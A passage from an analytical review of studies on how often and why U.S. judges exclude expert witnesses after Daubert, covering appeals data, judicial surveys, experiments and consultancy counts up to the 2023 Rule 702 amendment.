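Most of the imbalance in civil cases arises because defendants file far more challenges. Of every 100 challenges on appeal, about 90 target plaintiffs' experts, and about 60 of those succeed. The other 10 target defendants' experts, and about 5 succeed. If plaintiffs' challenges had succeeded as often as defendants' did, about 7 would have succeeded instead of 5, which would make little difference to the totals. Defendants would be expected to file more challenges if they have more to gain from excluding an expert, even if judges do not favor them. The difference in success rates might reflect bias, but defendants might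 also have hired better experts or chosen better targets.

State courts were more lenient towards plaintiffs' experts. Defendants made 82% of the civil challenges there and won 40% of them, compared with nearly two-thirds in federal court. *Daubert* did not bind the states, and many still used their own tests.

Risinger's figures include no exclusion rate from before *Daubert*, so they can't show whether *Daubert* made defendants more successful. He tried to measure growth in the number of disputes by counting opinions that cited *Frye* in earlier periods of the same length. In the federal district courts, 17 civil opinions cited *Frye* in the six years before *Daubert*, and 584 cited *Daubert* in the six years after it, a 34-fold increase.

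That almost certainly exaggerates the growth. Risinger found only 7 civil opinions citing *Frye* in district courts between 1981 and 1987, about one a year, while Dixon counted around 20 challenges a year in the early 1980s. Most lawyers challenging experts then apparently relied on other grounds, such as the expert's qualifications. After 1993, *Daubert* became the standard citation for almost any dispute about an expert. Dixon's figures are a better measure of the growth because they don't depend on citations to one case.

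### Criminal appeals before and after Daubert

Groscup, Penrod, Studebaker and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, compared appeals court opinions in criminal cases from the five and a half years on each side of the decision. They included all federal opinions that substantively discussed the admissibility of expert testimony and a random sample of such state opinions, for a total of 693 cases (372 federal and 321 state).

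Admission rates in these cases did not change significantly after *Daubert*. The trial courts had admitted 75% of the experts before the decision and 72% after it, while the appeals courts held that 68% were admissible before and 72% after. The rates also did not differ significantly between the early, middle and late years after *Daubert*.

The trial court figures are weak evidence of how strict trial judges were. In 97% of the cases, the appeal came from a private individual, normally a convicted defendant. Defendants appeal rulings that let in a prosecution expert or kept out a defense expert, because those rulings went against them. Almost any set of criminal appeals would therefore show a gap like the one in this sample, where trial judges had admitted 96% of the prosecution's experts and 8% of the defense's. The overall admission rate of 74% is close to the share of appeals that concerned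 a prosecution expert, which was 76%, and it might hardly have changed even if trial judges had become much stricter with both sides.

The appeals courts' own decisions are more informative. These courts held that 85% of the prosecution's experts and 19% of the defense's were admissible. The prosecution's figure was about 11 percentage points lower than at trial, and the defense's was about 11 points higher, so the appeals courts did not simply approve the trial judges' rulings.

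The average also combines kinds of expert with different admission rates. Police officers and others who testified about police procedures, such as how drug dealers operate, were involved in 239 of the 693 cases. They make up most of the group the researchers call technical experts, and trial courts admitted about 90% of that group in both periods. Among scientific experts, such as chemists and geneticists, the trial courts' admission rate fell from 66% to 50%. The groups were small (86 experts before and 50 after), and the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop could also mean only that more of the later appeals concerned excluded defense experts. Still, the effect of a stricter test for scientific evidence would be most likely to show up among scientific experts, who have little weight in the overall result.

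Groscup and colleagues counted a state's cases as "after" only once that state had adopted *Daubert*, so a 1998 ruling in a state that kept the Frye test counts as "before". This is reasonable if the formal standard is what matters. But if *Daubert* made judges everywhere more suspicious of experts, some of that change ended up in the "before" group, making the two groups look more alike.

The researchers measured the judges' reasoning by counting words. Average discussion of *Frye* fell from 136 words per opinion to about 23, and discussion of *Daubert* rose from 37 to 218. But on the specific questions the Supreme Court had suggested, the average opinion after *Daubert* contained only about 3 words on whether the expert's claim was testable, 5 on peer review and 7 on error rates. These averages include the many opinions that never mention the factors, but they are still far below the 218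 words on *Daubert* itself. Judges in criminal appeals had begun to cite the new test but did little of the analysis it calls for.

### What written opinions leave out

All of these studies miss rulings that judges announce from the bench without writing an opinion. In one of the best-known rulings on forensic evidence in the 1990s, Judge Matsch orally limited what handwriting experts could tell the jury in the Oklahoma City bombing case. Risinger notes that the ruling isn't in his data, although a transcript exists and his data include an opinion by another judge who followed it. Some written opinions also never reach Westlaw.

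Rulings without written opinions probably differ from the ones that researchers find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges rule on 100 challenges and exclude the expert in 40. They write opinions for 30 of the 40 exclusions, because exclusions need a careful explanation, but for only 15 of the 60 rulings that let the expert testify. A researcher would find 45 opinions, 30 of them exclusions, and report an exclusion rate of 67% when the true rate is 40%.

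This would not distort a comparison over time if judges' habits in writing opinions stayed the same, because the rate would be too high by a similar amount in both periods. But *Daubert* may have changed those habits. If judges begin to feel they should explain every ruling on an expert, they might now write up 30 of the 60 rulings that admit one. The researcher would then find 60 opinions, half of them exclusions, and report that the rate had fallen from 67% to 50%, even though the only change was that judges were writing more. The decline that Dixon and Gill found late in their period could partly reflect such a change. Some of the growth in challenges could also reflect longer opinions and fuller databases, although a sevenfold increase seems too large for these to explain all of it.

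Settlements and plea bargains remove still more cases from the sample. A plaintiff who expects to lose her expert may settle before the judge rules, and a guilty plea ends the case without a trial. Appeals narrow the sample further, because the prosecution generally cannot appeal an acquittal. If a judge wrongly excludes a prosecution expert and the jury acquits, no appeals court will review the ruling.

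Risinger thinks the omissions matter less for one of his main findings. He argues that if a federal judge had completely excluded a type of prosecution expert as unreliable, someone would almost certainly have written an opinion about it, at least the first time. He found no such opinion in the district courts. His argument seems right for a well-known technique such as handwriting comparison, but it is less convincing for a single police officer whose testimony went too far, since a judge could handle that with a brief oral ruling during the trial.

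### Why civil and criminal cases differ

Part of the contrast between civil and criminal cases comes from how exclusions were measured. The rise in civil exclusions was measured in district court opinions, while the flat criminal rate was measured in appeals, where it depends heavily on which rulings defendants choose to contest. The two results could therefore differ even if judges had changed their behavior equally in both kinds of case.

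The difference between civil and criminal defendants' success is harder to dismiss. In the federal appeals that Risinger counted, challenges to plaintiffs' experts succeeded nearly two-thirds of the time, while challenges to prosecution experts succeeded 9% of the time. In state courts, the prosecution lost about a quarter of 211 challenges to its experts. The burden of proof can't explain the difference, because the prosecution bears it, and strict screening should therefore help the accused if judges exclude the prosecution's experts.

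Even the criminal defendants who won on appeal gained little. Ten of them persuaded a federal appeals court that the trial judge had mishandled a defense expert. In seven of those cases the judge had held no *Daubert* hearing, and the usual remedy was to send the case back for one. Only one defendant won a new trial because the judge had wrongly excluded the expert, a critic of handwriting identification. Appeals courts overturned only one conviction, which rested partly on a portable breath test, because they found the prosecution's expert evidence unreliable.

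The most obvious explanation is that the experts do different work. A police chemist who identifies cocaine performs a routine test, while a toxicologist in a civil suit may be the first person to claim that a particular drug causes a particular disease, so one would expect judges to exclude them at different rates. But some forensic techniques are routine only because courts have admitted them for decades. Groscup and colleagues suggest that judges may not reexamine familiar evidence such as fingerprints and may regard experts who work for the state as inherently reliable. If so, exclusion rates differ partly because judges examine some experts less closely than others.

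Risinger himself also raises the possibility that the two sides object differently. A convicted defendant has little to lose by raising every available argument on appeal, and many of those arguments will be weak. Prosecutors may object only to defense experts who are easy to exclude. This would produce a low success rate for the accused and a high one for the prosecution. It probably explains much of the gap on appeal. It explains less of the gap in the district courts, where lawyers have to decide which objections are worth the judge's time. However, there were only 12 defense challenges in the district courts, which is too few to say much.

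Money might also matter. A drug company can pay specialists to challenge a plaintiff's expert, and most criminal defendants can't afford to do the same to a crime laboratory. Groscup and colleagues found that defendants with public defenders did about as well on expert evidence as those with private lawyers. This is evidence against the idea that public defenders are the problem, but it is a weak test of whether money matters, because few private defense lawyers have resources close to those of a corporate defendant.

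Finally, judges may be less sympathetic to civil plaintiffs and criminal defendants. The best evidence that judges' own views affect these rulings comes from *The Role of Ideology in Judicial Evaluations of Experts*, a study of a series of civil lawsuits in which the same plaintiffs' experts faced repeated challenges. If the quality of each expert's testimony stayed constant, it could not explain why rulings on that expert differed. The study found that ideology played an important part in the decision to exclude. There is no equivalent test for criminal cases. Risinger does not claim that his numbers prove a double standard, and he allows that prosecutors may usually offer dependable experts while plaintiffs and criminal defendants usually offer "garbage". To check, he examined individual kinds of evidence in criminal cases, including bite marks, handwriting and polygraphs.

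## Surveys and experiments with judges

Surveys can cover rulings that judges never put in writing. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed trial judges in 1991, two years before *Daubert*, and again in 1998. The answers, like RAND's sample of opinions, suggest that judges became stricter. Other researchers have tested whether judges understand science well enough to exclude the right experts, with less encouraging results.

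### Exclusions in the most recent trial

Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002), in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*, report the Center's 1991 and 1998 surveys of judges and its 1999 survey of lawyers. For both judge surveys, the Center wrote to every active federal district judge. It received 335 usable replies in 1991 (a response rate of 65%) and 303 in 1998 (51%). In 1999 it wrote to the lead lawyers in the trials that the 1998 judges had described, leaving out government lawyers because they rarely answer surveys. Of the 458 lawyers, 302 replied (66%).

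The judges answered questions about their most recent civil trial with expert testimony. In 1998 they were instructed to check the court's docket and not to pick a more interesting earlier trial. This was sensible because a judge is more likely to remember a dramatic exclusion than a routine ruling.

The judges had limited or excluded some expert testimony in 25% of these trials in 1991 and 41% in 1998. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 16 percentage points in samples of this size. Nonresponse is a more serious worry, because about half of the judges didn't answer in 1998. But if the true figure that year were 25%, the missing judges would have limited or excluded testimony in only about 8% of their trials. The researchers found no sign of so large a difference. Late replies resembled prompt ones, and most of the 21 missing judges the researchers contacted said they were too busy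 or the survey was too long. Krafka and colleagues don't regard these checks as conclusive.

The article also gives two denominators for the 41%, describing it in one place as a share of all the trials and in another as a share of the trials in which the judge ruled on admissibility. Nobody disputed admissibility in 46% of the 1998 trials. If the 41% refers to all trials, judges limited or excluded something in about three quarters of the trials with a dispute over admissibility. If it refers only to disputed trials, they did so in about 22% of all trials. The first reading fits the rest of the article better.

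Most of these rulings were probably partial. About a third of the lawyers (32%) said their client had hired an expert who did not testify, and 15% of that group, or about 5% of all the lawyers who replied, said the judge had excluded an expert. About 18% of all the lawyers who replied had expected to call an expert but later decided not to. Some of them may have been avoiding a challenge, but others may have found that they didn't need the witness.

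### Why completed trials understate exclusion

The Center asked only about trials in which at least one expert testified. If a judge excluded every expert, or if an exclusion led to summary judgment or a settlement, the case could not appear in the survey.

In a hypothetical set of 100 lawsuits, each depends on one expert for the plaintiff. The judge excludes 20 of the experts, limits 20 and admits 60 in full. The 20 plaintiffs without an expert lose at summary judgment, so a survey of the remaining 80 trials would find limits in 20, or 25%, although the judge excluded or limited 40% of the experts. If a stricter judge excludes 50 experts, limits 15 and admits 35 in full, the survey would find limits in 15 of 50 trials, or 30%, although the true share is 65%. The survey would understate the share under both judges and show an increase of 5 percentage points instead of 25.

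Settlements could make the 41% figure too high, because close disputes over experts are more likely than clear ones to reach trial. But this effect is less certain than the opposite effect of leaving out cases that ended because of an exclusion, so 41% is probably too low for litigation as a whole.

Krafka and colleagues think that the overall exclusion rate rose more than their figures show, because rulings were moving to an earlier stage. Judges had ruled on a motion in limine, a request made before trial to keep evidence from the jury, in 32% of trials in 1991 and 72% in 1998. The 1998 figure covers only trials in which someone disputed admissibility, and the article doesn't make clear whether the 1991 figure does too, so the rise may have been smaller. The share of judges who used pretrial hearings on expert testimony rose from 51% to 77%, which is better evidence of a move towards early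 screening.

Judges' impressions were less consistent. Among those who had served before *Daubert*, 33% said they now admitted expert evidence less often, but 60% said their procedures had not changed much. Among lawyers with enough experience to compare, 61% said judges admitted it less often. Answers about particular trials are better evidence than these impressions, because a judge can check what happened in one trial but has to guess at a trend in her own behavior.

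### The reasons judges cited

The 1998 questionnaire listed 15 possible reasons for limiting or excluding testimony, and judges could tick as many as applied.

| Reason | Share of trials with a limit or exclusion, 1998 |
|---|---|
| Testimony not relevant | 47% |
| Witness not qualified | 42% |
| Testimony would not help the jury or judge | 40% |
| Unreliable facts or data | 22% |
| More prejudicial than informative | 21% |
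| Unreliable principles or methods | 18% |
| Unreliable application to the facts | About 10% |
| Lack of general acceptance, lack of peer review, or too little testing | Under 8% each |
| Unfalsifiable theory, or unknown or excessive error rate | Under 2% each |

If the 41% refers to all trials, about 120 judges answered this question, so "under 2%" means at most two of them. The leading reasons had also changed little since 1991, when 40% of the judges who excluded testimony said it would not have helped and 36% said the witness was not qualified. The earlier questionnaire did not list relevance as a reason. So judges were excluding more testimony after *Daubert*, but mostly on grounds they could have used before it.

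This could mean that the Supreme Court encouraged judges to screen experts without changing what they looked for, but it could also reflect the mix of experts in these trials. Most were not the kind at issue in *Daubert*. Medical and mental health specialists made up 42.5% of the 1,281 experts, and economists were the largest single profession at nearly 12%. Fewer than 8% came from scientific specialties such as chemistry and toxicology. The survey also went out before *Kumho Tire* extended the reliability requirement to all experts, so judges had less reason to ask about falsifiability when the expert was an economist or an engineer.

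The restriction to completed trials probably also distorts the results on reasons for exclusion. Excluding a toxicologist for unreliable methods can end a lawsuit, which removes the ruling from the sample, whereas a case usually still goes to trial and is counted after an unqualified second witness is excluded. Doubts about scientific methods were therefore probably a more common reason for exclusion than the table suggests, though the survey can't show how much more common.

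### How lawyers changed their practice

Krafka and colleagues also asked the lawyers how they had adapted to *Daubert*. Fifty-four percent said they filed more motions in limine to exclude opposing experts, 41% said they objected more often at trial, and 24% said they moved for summary judgment more often after a judge had limited or excluded the other side's expert. With their own experts, 48% said they looked more closely at the credentials of people they might hire, 40% said they were more involved in preparing the testimony, and 22% said they hired experts earlier. Thirty-five percent said their approach had not changed much.

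These answers support Dixon and Gill's suggestion that the exclusion rate in their RAND study fell in the late 1990s partly because lawyers were offering more credible experts. They also support the competing explanation that lawyers were filing more motions, including weak ones. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, since many lawyers were presumably doing both.

It is also unclear whether the experts improved. More involvement by the lawyer may produce a better-reasoned report, or just one that is harder for the other side to attack. In both surveys, judges ranked experts who "abandon objectivity and become advocates" as the most frequent problem. In 1998 judges rated its frequency at an average of 3.69 on a scale from 1 (very infrequent) to 5 (very frequent), and lawyers rated it at 3.72. Testimony of questionable validity or reliability averaged 2.86 among judges. These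 ratings reflect how common a problem seemed, and judges who have learned to look for bad testimony may notice more of it. Still, the judges who had become stricter did not describe an obvious improvement.

### Whether judges can recognize flawed science

For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges, chosen to be nationally representative, about the *Daubert* factors. The response rate for the main part, a telephone interview, was 71%. The judges overwhelmingly supported gatekeeping, whichever test their own state used, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rate.

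If an expert claims that a drug causes birth defects in susceptible women but can identify those women only by their children's defects, her theory is unfalsifiable, because no study could prove it wrong. To measure a technique's error rate, someone has to test it on samples for which the right answer is known. For example, a researcher could give a firearms examiner 1,000 pairs of bullets from different guns and count how often he declares a match. In Judicature's *Up to the Courts*, a judge recalls asking an expert for the error rate of his method. The expert said it was zero, because the defendant had been convicted in every case he had testified in. But those convictions may have resulted from his testimony, so they can't show that it was correct.

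The 5% and 4% figures depend on how strictly the researchers defined a clear understanding, and explaining a concept over the telephone is harder than following an explanation in a lawyer's brief. The judges were also state judges, and only a little over half came from states that followed *Daubert*. But the Center's survey found a similar pattern among federal judges, who were bound by *Daubert*. They almost never gave falsifiability or error rates as a reason for excluding an expert.

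CSAFE (2025), a research center for forensic statistics, summarizes a survey in which judges on average underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lawyers, lay people and even some forensic practitioners did. The judges considered DNA evidence the most reliable kind and bite marks and shoeprints the least. Judges with more training in forensic science also reported excluding a higher percentage of evidence. The training may have made them more critical, or judges who were already skeptical may have sought out more training. Their higher exclusion rate also doesn't show that they excluded the right evidence.

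In a study published in 2000, psychologists Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested whether the quality of research affects judges' decisions to admit it. They gave Florida judges a description of a workplace harassment lawsuit in which a psychologist wanted to testify about an experiment. Every judge read about the same lawsuit, but they were randomly given different versions of the experiment. One version was sound. The others had no proper control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or an experimenter who knew which group each participant was in. The judges also read either that a peer-reviewed journal had published the work or that it was unpublished. Neither the flaws nor publication had a significant effect on whether the judges would admit the testimony.

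Kovera and McAuliff knew which versions were flawed, so they could test judges' accuracy better than researchers who study real rulings can. The design has weaknesses as a model of a courtroom, though. No opposing lawyer pointed out the flaws. Florida still used the Frye test, under which a judge could reasonably care more about whether psychologists accepted the method than about one experiment's design. Most of the judges would have excluded the psychologist whichever version they read, which left little room for the flaws to affect their decisions.

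This last weakness matters most, because judges depend heavily on the parties for help. In the 1998 survey, 74% of judges said they never appointed their own expert, and 91% never appointed a technical adviser. Of the judges who had experience with experts' written reports, 58% said the reports helped them decide whether to admit testimony. But 30% of lawyers who had received a report from the other side complained that it did not reveal the basis for the expert's opinions. If a report omits the expert's reasoning, the opposing lawyer may not find the flaw either, leaving the judge in much the same position as the judges in the experiment.

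### Error rates without numbers

Meixner and Diamond (2014), in *The Hidden Daubert Factor*, reached a more favorable view of judges by studying what they wrote in 208 federal district court cases. They argued that a judge can assess a method's potential for error without giving a figure or using the term "error rate". For example, a judge who writes that a study had no comparison group, so its result might reflect coincidence rather than cause, is explaining how the method could go wrong. Meixner and Diamond included this kind of criticism under error rate when they counted the words judges devoted to each *Daubert* factor.

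Under this definition, judges discussed error more often and at greater length than any other *Daubert* factor, and their discussion of it predicted whether they admitted the evidence. Meixner and Diamond concluded that judges put substantial effort into examining methods directly. They contrasted this with relying on outward signs of quality, such as peer review and general acceptance, which a judge can check without understanding the science.

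The result helps explain how judges could regularly exclude experts while showing as little understanding as Gatowski and colleagues found. A judge who can't define an error rate may still see that a doctor never considered other causes of a patient's illness. The result also suggests that counting explicit references to the factors, as Groscup and colleagues did in criminal appeals, underestimates how much judges examine methods.

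Still, the broad definition makes the finding less surprising. Almost any criticism of an expert's method is a reason to think the method might give a wrong answer, so a category that includes all such criticism was likely to be the largest. It is also unclear why the category predicts the ruling, because an opinion would look similar whether the judge's analysis of the flaws led her to exclude the expert or she decided for some other reason and then wrote at length about the flaws to justify it.

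Even if the analysis does drive the ruling, it may be mistaken. Meixner and Diamond measured whether judges engaged with the science, while Kovera and McAuliff measured whether judges responded to actual flaws, so both results could be right. Judges may handle a flaw well once a lawyer has explained it but miss the same flaw when reading alone. An experiment could test this explanation by giving only some judges an opposing brief.

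### Different judges, the same experts

*The Role of Ideology in Judicial Evaluations of Experts*, by the economist Eric Helland, linked exclusions to judges' ideology by comparing repeated rulings on the same plaintiffs' experts. The study gave each expert a "fixed effect", which controls for anything about that expert's testimony that stays constant from case to case.

A made-up example shows why judges of different political leanings should be compared on their rulings about the same expert. Every judge excludes Dr. Baker, a weak expert, 70% of the time and Dr. Adams, a strong one, 20% of the time. Judges of one leaning happen to hear Baker in 80 of their 100 cases and Adams in 20, while judges of the other leaning hear Baker in 20 and Adams in 80. The first group therefore excludes 60% of experts and the second 30%, even though both groups treat each expert identically. The gap comes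 entirely from which experts each group heard, and it disappears when rulings on Baker are compared only with other rulings on Baker.

In Helland's data, the effect of ideology remained after he controlled for the applicable law. This is evidence against formalism, the view that the law leaves judges so little discretion that their preferences hardly matter. It doesn't show that the law has no influence, and Helland was testing the more moderate theory that judges follow their preferences within limits set by the law.

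A fixed effect can't control for changes in an expert's testimony over time. An expert who loses once may write a better report the next time, and the other side may find better objections. Judges may also be influenced by earlier rulings. In *Expert Histories*, Cheng describes a common worry among lawyers and experts that one exclusion will make later ones more likely. These complications would produce a false effect of ideology only if they were related to which judges heard the later cases, which is possible but not obviously likely.

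Ideological differences in exclusion rates also imply a minimum amount of error. If two groups of judges receive identical testimony, and one group excludes 60% of it while the other excludes 30%, their error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points, because opposite rulings on the same testimony can't both be correct. Some testimony may be so borderline that either ruling would be legally acceptable, which would reduce this minimum. Disagreement alone doesn't show which group makes more errors.

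### Exclusion rates and accuracy

To illustrate the difference between strictness and accuracy, suppose 100 experts are challenged, of whom 40 are unreliable and 60 are reliable. One judge is good at telling them apart, and another can't do it at all.

| | Unreliable experts excluded | Reliable experts excluded | Exclusion rate | Unreliable share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who can tell them apart | 32 of 40 | 8 of 60 | 40% | 13% |
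| Judge who can't | 16 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 40% | 40% |
| The same judge, after becoming stricter | 28 of 40 | 42 of 60 | 70% | 40% |

The first two judges have the same exclusion rate, but the share of unreliable testimony that juries hear is three times as large in the second judge's court. When the second judge becomes stricter, juries hear fewer experts, but the proportion who are unreliable stays the same. The additional experts excluded include 18 reliable and 12 unreliable ones. If most of them were testifying for plaintiffs, the change would also shift outcomes towards defendants without improving the evidence.

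Real judges are presumably somewhere between these two, but the studies don't show where. A rise like the one from 25% to 41% is therefore consistent with better evidence at trial but does not establish it.

Strict screening could also improve evidence indirectly, by leading lawyers to hire better experts, but only if better experts are more likely to survive a challenge. Otherwise, lawyers have no reason to pay more for them. Lawyers have good reason to improve whatever judges can assess, and qualifications are easy to assess. Lack of qualifications was the second most common reason for exclusion in 1998, and the change lawyers most often reported in choosing and preparing their own experts was closer scrutiny of credentials. *Daubert* may therefore have led lawyers, in some cases, to hire experts with better credentials but no more reliable methods.

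## Counts of exclusion rulings since 2000

RAND's sample ends in 1999, and the Federal Judicial Center last surveyed judges in 1998. Consultancies have done much of the systematic counting since then. They employ accountants and economists who testify for a fee, so they have a professional interest in how often judges exclude such witnesses. Their counts mostly cover experts who estimate the plaintiff's losses, and provide little information about toxicologists and epidemiologists, whose exclusion is more likely to end a lawsuit. But the counts are detailed enough to show how much an exclusion rate depends on its definition.

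### Damages experts in intellectual property cases

*A Detailed Study of Court Decisions on Admissibility of Intellectual Property Damages*, by Sundararaman and Tyler of the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, is the most detailed of these counts. They searched the legal database Lexis for federal rulings from 2015 to 2020 in patent, copyright, trademark and trade secret lawsuits, and kept those in which a judge ruled on a challenge to a damages expert. In a patent case, such an expert often estimates the royalty that the defendant would have agreed to pay for a license.

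The search produced 305 rulings. One ruling may cover several experts, and one expert may face several objections, so Sundararaman and Tyler divided the rulings into 403 "expert-orders" (one per expert) and then into 1,294 "decisions" (one per challenge to an expert's opinion). If a lawyer objects that an expert relied on licenses for a different technology and also assumed the wrong date for the hypothetical royalty negotiation, the two objections normally count as two decisions in one expert-order.

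Judges excluded the challenged opinion in 24% of the decisions. They upheld at least one challenge against 46% of the experts, and every challenge against 17%. Some experts in that last group could still testify, because nobody had challenged their other opinions. The gap between 24% and 46% is to be expected, since an expert who faces three independent challenges, each with a 24% chance of success, would lose at least one 56% of the time.

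Opponents challenged plaintiffs' experts about 2.5 times as often as defendants' experts (923 decisions compared with 371). Sundararaman and Tyler note that a defendant's expert might only rebut the plaintiff's, which leaves less to attack. The exclusion rates were 24% for plaintiffs' experts and 25% for defendants' experts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Plaintiffs' experts accounted for 70% of all exclusions because they were challenged more often.

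Equal rates don't prove that judges treated the two sides alike. If defendants' lawyers file more challenges, some of the additional ones may be weak, which would lower the defendants' success rate. The rates are also averages across types of challenge, and the two sides' rates differ for some types. Damages experts in patent cases have to separate the value of the patented feature from the value of the rest of the product, which lawyers call apportionment. Apportionment challenges succeeded against 33% of plaintiffs' experts' opinions and 16% of defendants', probably because a plaintiff's expert has more reason to attribute too much of the product's value to the patented feature.

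Only 27 decisions concerned an expert's qualifications. Judges excluded the expert in 4 of them, and none of the 4 was a plaintiff's expert. In the Center's 1998 survey, by contrast, lack of qualifications was the second most common reason for exclusion. Lawyers may have learned to hire experts with better credentials, but patent cases involve enough money to attract well-qualified experts anyway.

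The differences between judges were much larger than the difference between the parties. Among the ten judges with the most decisions, five excluded the opinion in at most 11% of their decisions, and four did so in 32% to 42%. The judges with the highest rate (42%) and the lowest (0%) both sat in the Eastern District of Texas. They may have heard different kinds of cases, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The two busiest judges in the sample made 20% of all the decisions, so the overall exclusion rate depends heavily on a few people.

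The Texas district may also be an example of the selection effect. Patent owners filed many of their lawsuits there until the Supreme Court restricted their choice of court in 2017. The district's exclusion rate then fell to 10%, while the rate elsewhere rose from 24% to 27%. Sundararaman and Tyler think the mix of cases is more likely to have changed than the judges. Plaintiffs with risky experts may have been choosing the district because they expected it to be lenient, which would have raised its exclusion rate.

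Like RAND, Sundararaman and Tyler could study only written rulings. In their experience, judges are more likely to write one when they exclude at least part of an expert's opinion. The true rates are therefore probably lower than 24% and 46%, but they know of no way to estimate by how much.

### PwC's yearly counts of financial experts

The accounting and consulting firm PwC has the longest series of counts, which starts in 2000, after *Kumho Tire* extended the reliability requirement to financial experts. PwC's *2022 Daubert Study* covers 3,342 challenges to accountants, economists, appraisers and other financial experts through 2021. The total at the end of 2015 was 2,014, according to Mondaq (2016), close to the 2,127 motions in the main study of court files. Crisco (2014) points out in *Five Keys to Minimize Daubert Exclusions of Your Financial Expert Witnesses* that PwC relies on published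 opinions. Its rates are therefore open to the same doubt as those of Sundararaman and Tyler.

PwC also counted challenges to experts of every kind, which rose from 253 in 2000 to 869 in 2009, according to *Daubert and Kumho Tire case digests added to BVLaw* (2010), a notice from BVR, a publisher for business appraisers. BVR's *Want to Daubert the opposing expert?* (2011) reports that 2010 had a record number of challenges and the second-highest exclusion rate since 2000. As in RAND's data, a high exclusion rate alongside more challenges suggests that judges became stricter, but one year of data is weak evidence, and some of the growth in challenges may reflect more complete databases.

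The exclusion rate for financial experts alone was steady for a long time and then fell. Judges excluded 44% of challenged financial experts in 2015, about the same as the average since 2000, according to the law blog 717 Madison Place. Sundararaman and Tyler cite a rate of 33% from PwC's 2022 edition, apparently for 2021. This is very unlikely to be the average since 2000, because the average up to 2016 was about 45%, and the rate after 2016 would have to be around 10% to bring the average down to 33%. PwC's rates for accountants and economists in 2020 and 2021 were between 27% and 40%.

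The fall was steepest for accountants, from 62% in 2016 to 29% in 2020, while the number of challenges was rising. The reasons are unclear, as they are for the decline RAND found in the late 1990s.

According to a newsletter from IR Global, a network of professional firms, PwC found that 67% of challenges up to 2016 were to plaintiffs' experts and 33% to defendants'. The split was nearly the same in the decisions Sundararaman and Tyler studied (71% and 29%). These shares don't measure how often the challenges succeeded.

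### Why rates from a quarter to a half can all be right

A third consultancy, CRA, counts rulings on damages experts in patent cases. Its *Recent trends in Rule 702 decisions* (2024) treats testimony as excluded if the judge granted, even in part, a motion to exclude or limit it. The table lists this definition with the others.

| Count | Unit | What counts as an exclusion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
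| Sundararaman and Tyler, intellectual property, 2015–2020 | One challenge to an opinion | The challenge succeeds | 24% |
| The same rulings | One expert | At least one challenge succeeds | 46% |
| The same rulings | One expert | Every challenge succeeds | 17% |
| PwC, intellectual property, 2000–2021 | One challenged expert | Full or partial exclusion | 47% |
| PwC, all financial experts, 2021 | One challenged expert | Full or partial exclusion | 33% |
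| CRA, patent damages, 2023 | One court decision on an expert | Motion granted at least in part | 41% |

The 24%, 46% and 17% rates all come from the same rulings, so judges' strictness can't explain the differences between them. The two PwC rates differ partly because of the field. An expert who estimates a royalty has to describe a negotiation that never took place, which gives the other side plenty to attack. The rates also cover different periods, one 22 years and the other a single year, and this may account for some of the gap.

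CRA's overall exclusion rate for 2023 was 41%, but the most successful type of methodological challenge, to the calculation of a royalty, succeeded 31% of the time. The overall rate is higher because it counts experts, so an expert who survives one objection but loses on another is counted as excluded.

When a study reports that half of all challenges succeed, judges have barred fewer than half of the challenged experts from testifying. In most of the successful challenges, the judge excludes an argument or a calculation, and the expert still testifies before the jury. Lower figures that leave out these partial exclusions are no better at measuring the effect on lawsuits, because losing one calculation can matter a great deal if the rest of the damages claim depends on it.

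### The evidence behind the 2023 amendment

Supporters of the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 relied mostly on counts of how judges described the legal standard, and much less on exclusion rates. The rules committee was initially concerned with forensic science. Its reporter recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that a symposium and a report by presidential science advisers persuaded him that forensic experts routinely overstate their conclusions. He then told the committee about a law review article with the broader complaint that federal courts were ignoring some of the rule's requirements.

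Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations, law firms and defense lawyers' organizations, supplied much of the data. Its members would generally gain from stricter screening of plaintiffs' experts. In a comment to the committee, it traced misstatements of the standard to three older appeals court decisions and found that 212 federal cases between January 2015 and September 2020 had repeated one of those misstatements. One example, given in the coalition's *Why Loudermill Speaks Louder Than the Rule* (2020), is that the factual basis of an expert's opinion affects how much the jury should believe it but not whether the jury may hear it. The rule, however, requires the judge to check that basis.

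The coalition's largest count, Jackson and Trask's *Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2021), covers 1,059 federal opinions from the full year of 2020 that admitted, partly admitted or excluded expert testimony. Both worked at the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, and Jackson was a fellow of the coalition. In 65% of the opinions, the judge did not mention that the proponent must show admissibility by a preponderance of the evidence. In 13%, the judge described a presumption in favor of admitting experts, and 6% included both the burden of proof and the presumption, which are incompatible. In 57 of the 93 federal districts, judges within the same district disagreed about whether to apply the preponderance standard.

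This is good evidence that judges described the standard inconsistently, but weaker evidence that they were lax. A judge can apply the burden of proof without reciting it, especially if the expert is clearly reliable or clearly not. Jackson and Trask recorded whether each judge admitted the testimony, but they did not report separate admission rates for judges who stated the standard correctly and those who did not. In some of their examples, the judge's wording would not have predicted the result. A New Jersey judge wrote that he had to err on the side of admission, then excluded the expert's opinion as "inadmissible wool gathering". A Minnesota judge stated the burden correctly and admitted the testimony.

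A later statement by Lawyers for Civil Justice (2022) made the problem sound larger by referring to 882 "instances" of error in the 1,059 opinions. That number equals the sum of the 686 opinions that did not mention the preponderance standard, the 135 that described a presumption, and the 61 that mentioned the standard but also described a presumption. Each of the 135 also belongs to one of the other two groups, depending on whether it mentioned the standard. At most 747 different opinions (686 plus 61), or 71%, can therefore contain an error of these kinds.

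Other defense groups also supported the amendment, including the defense lawyers' organization DRI and the International Association of Defense Counsel (2020), whose roughly 2,500 members are corporate and insurance defense lawyers and insurance executives. Their interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and anyone can look up the opinions Jackson and Trask cite. But none of these counts measured how much unreliable testimony reached juries because a judge misstated the rule.

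### Exclusion rates before and after December 2023

Two published counts of patent cases compare exclusions before and after the amendment took effect. Neither shows a clear change in the overall rate.

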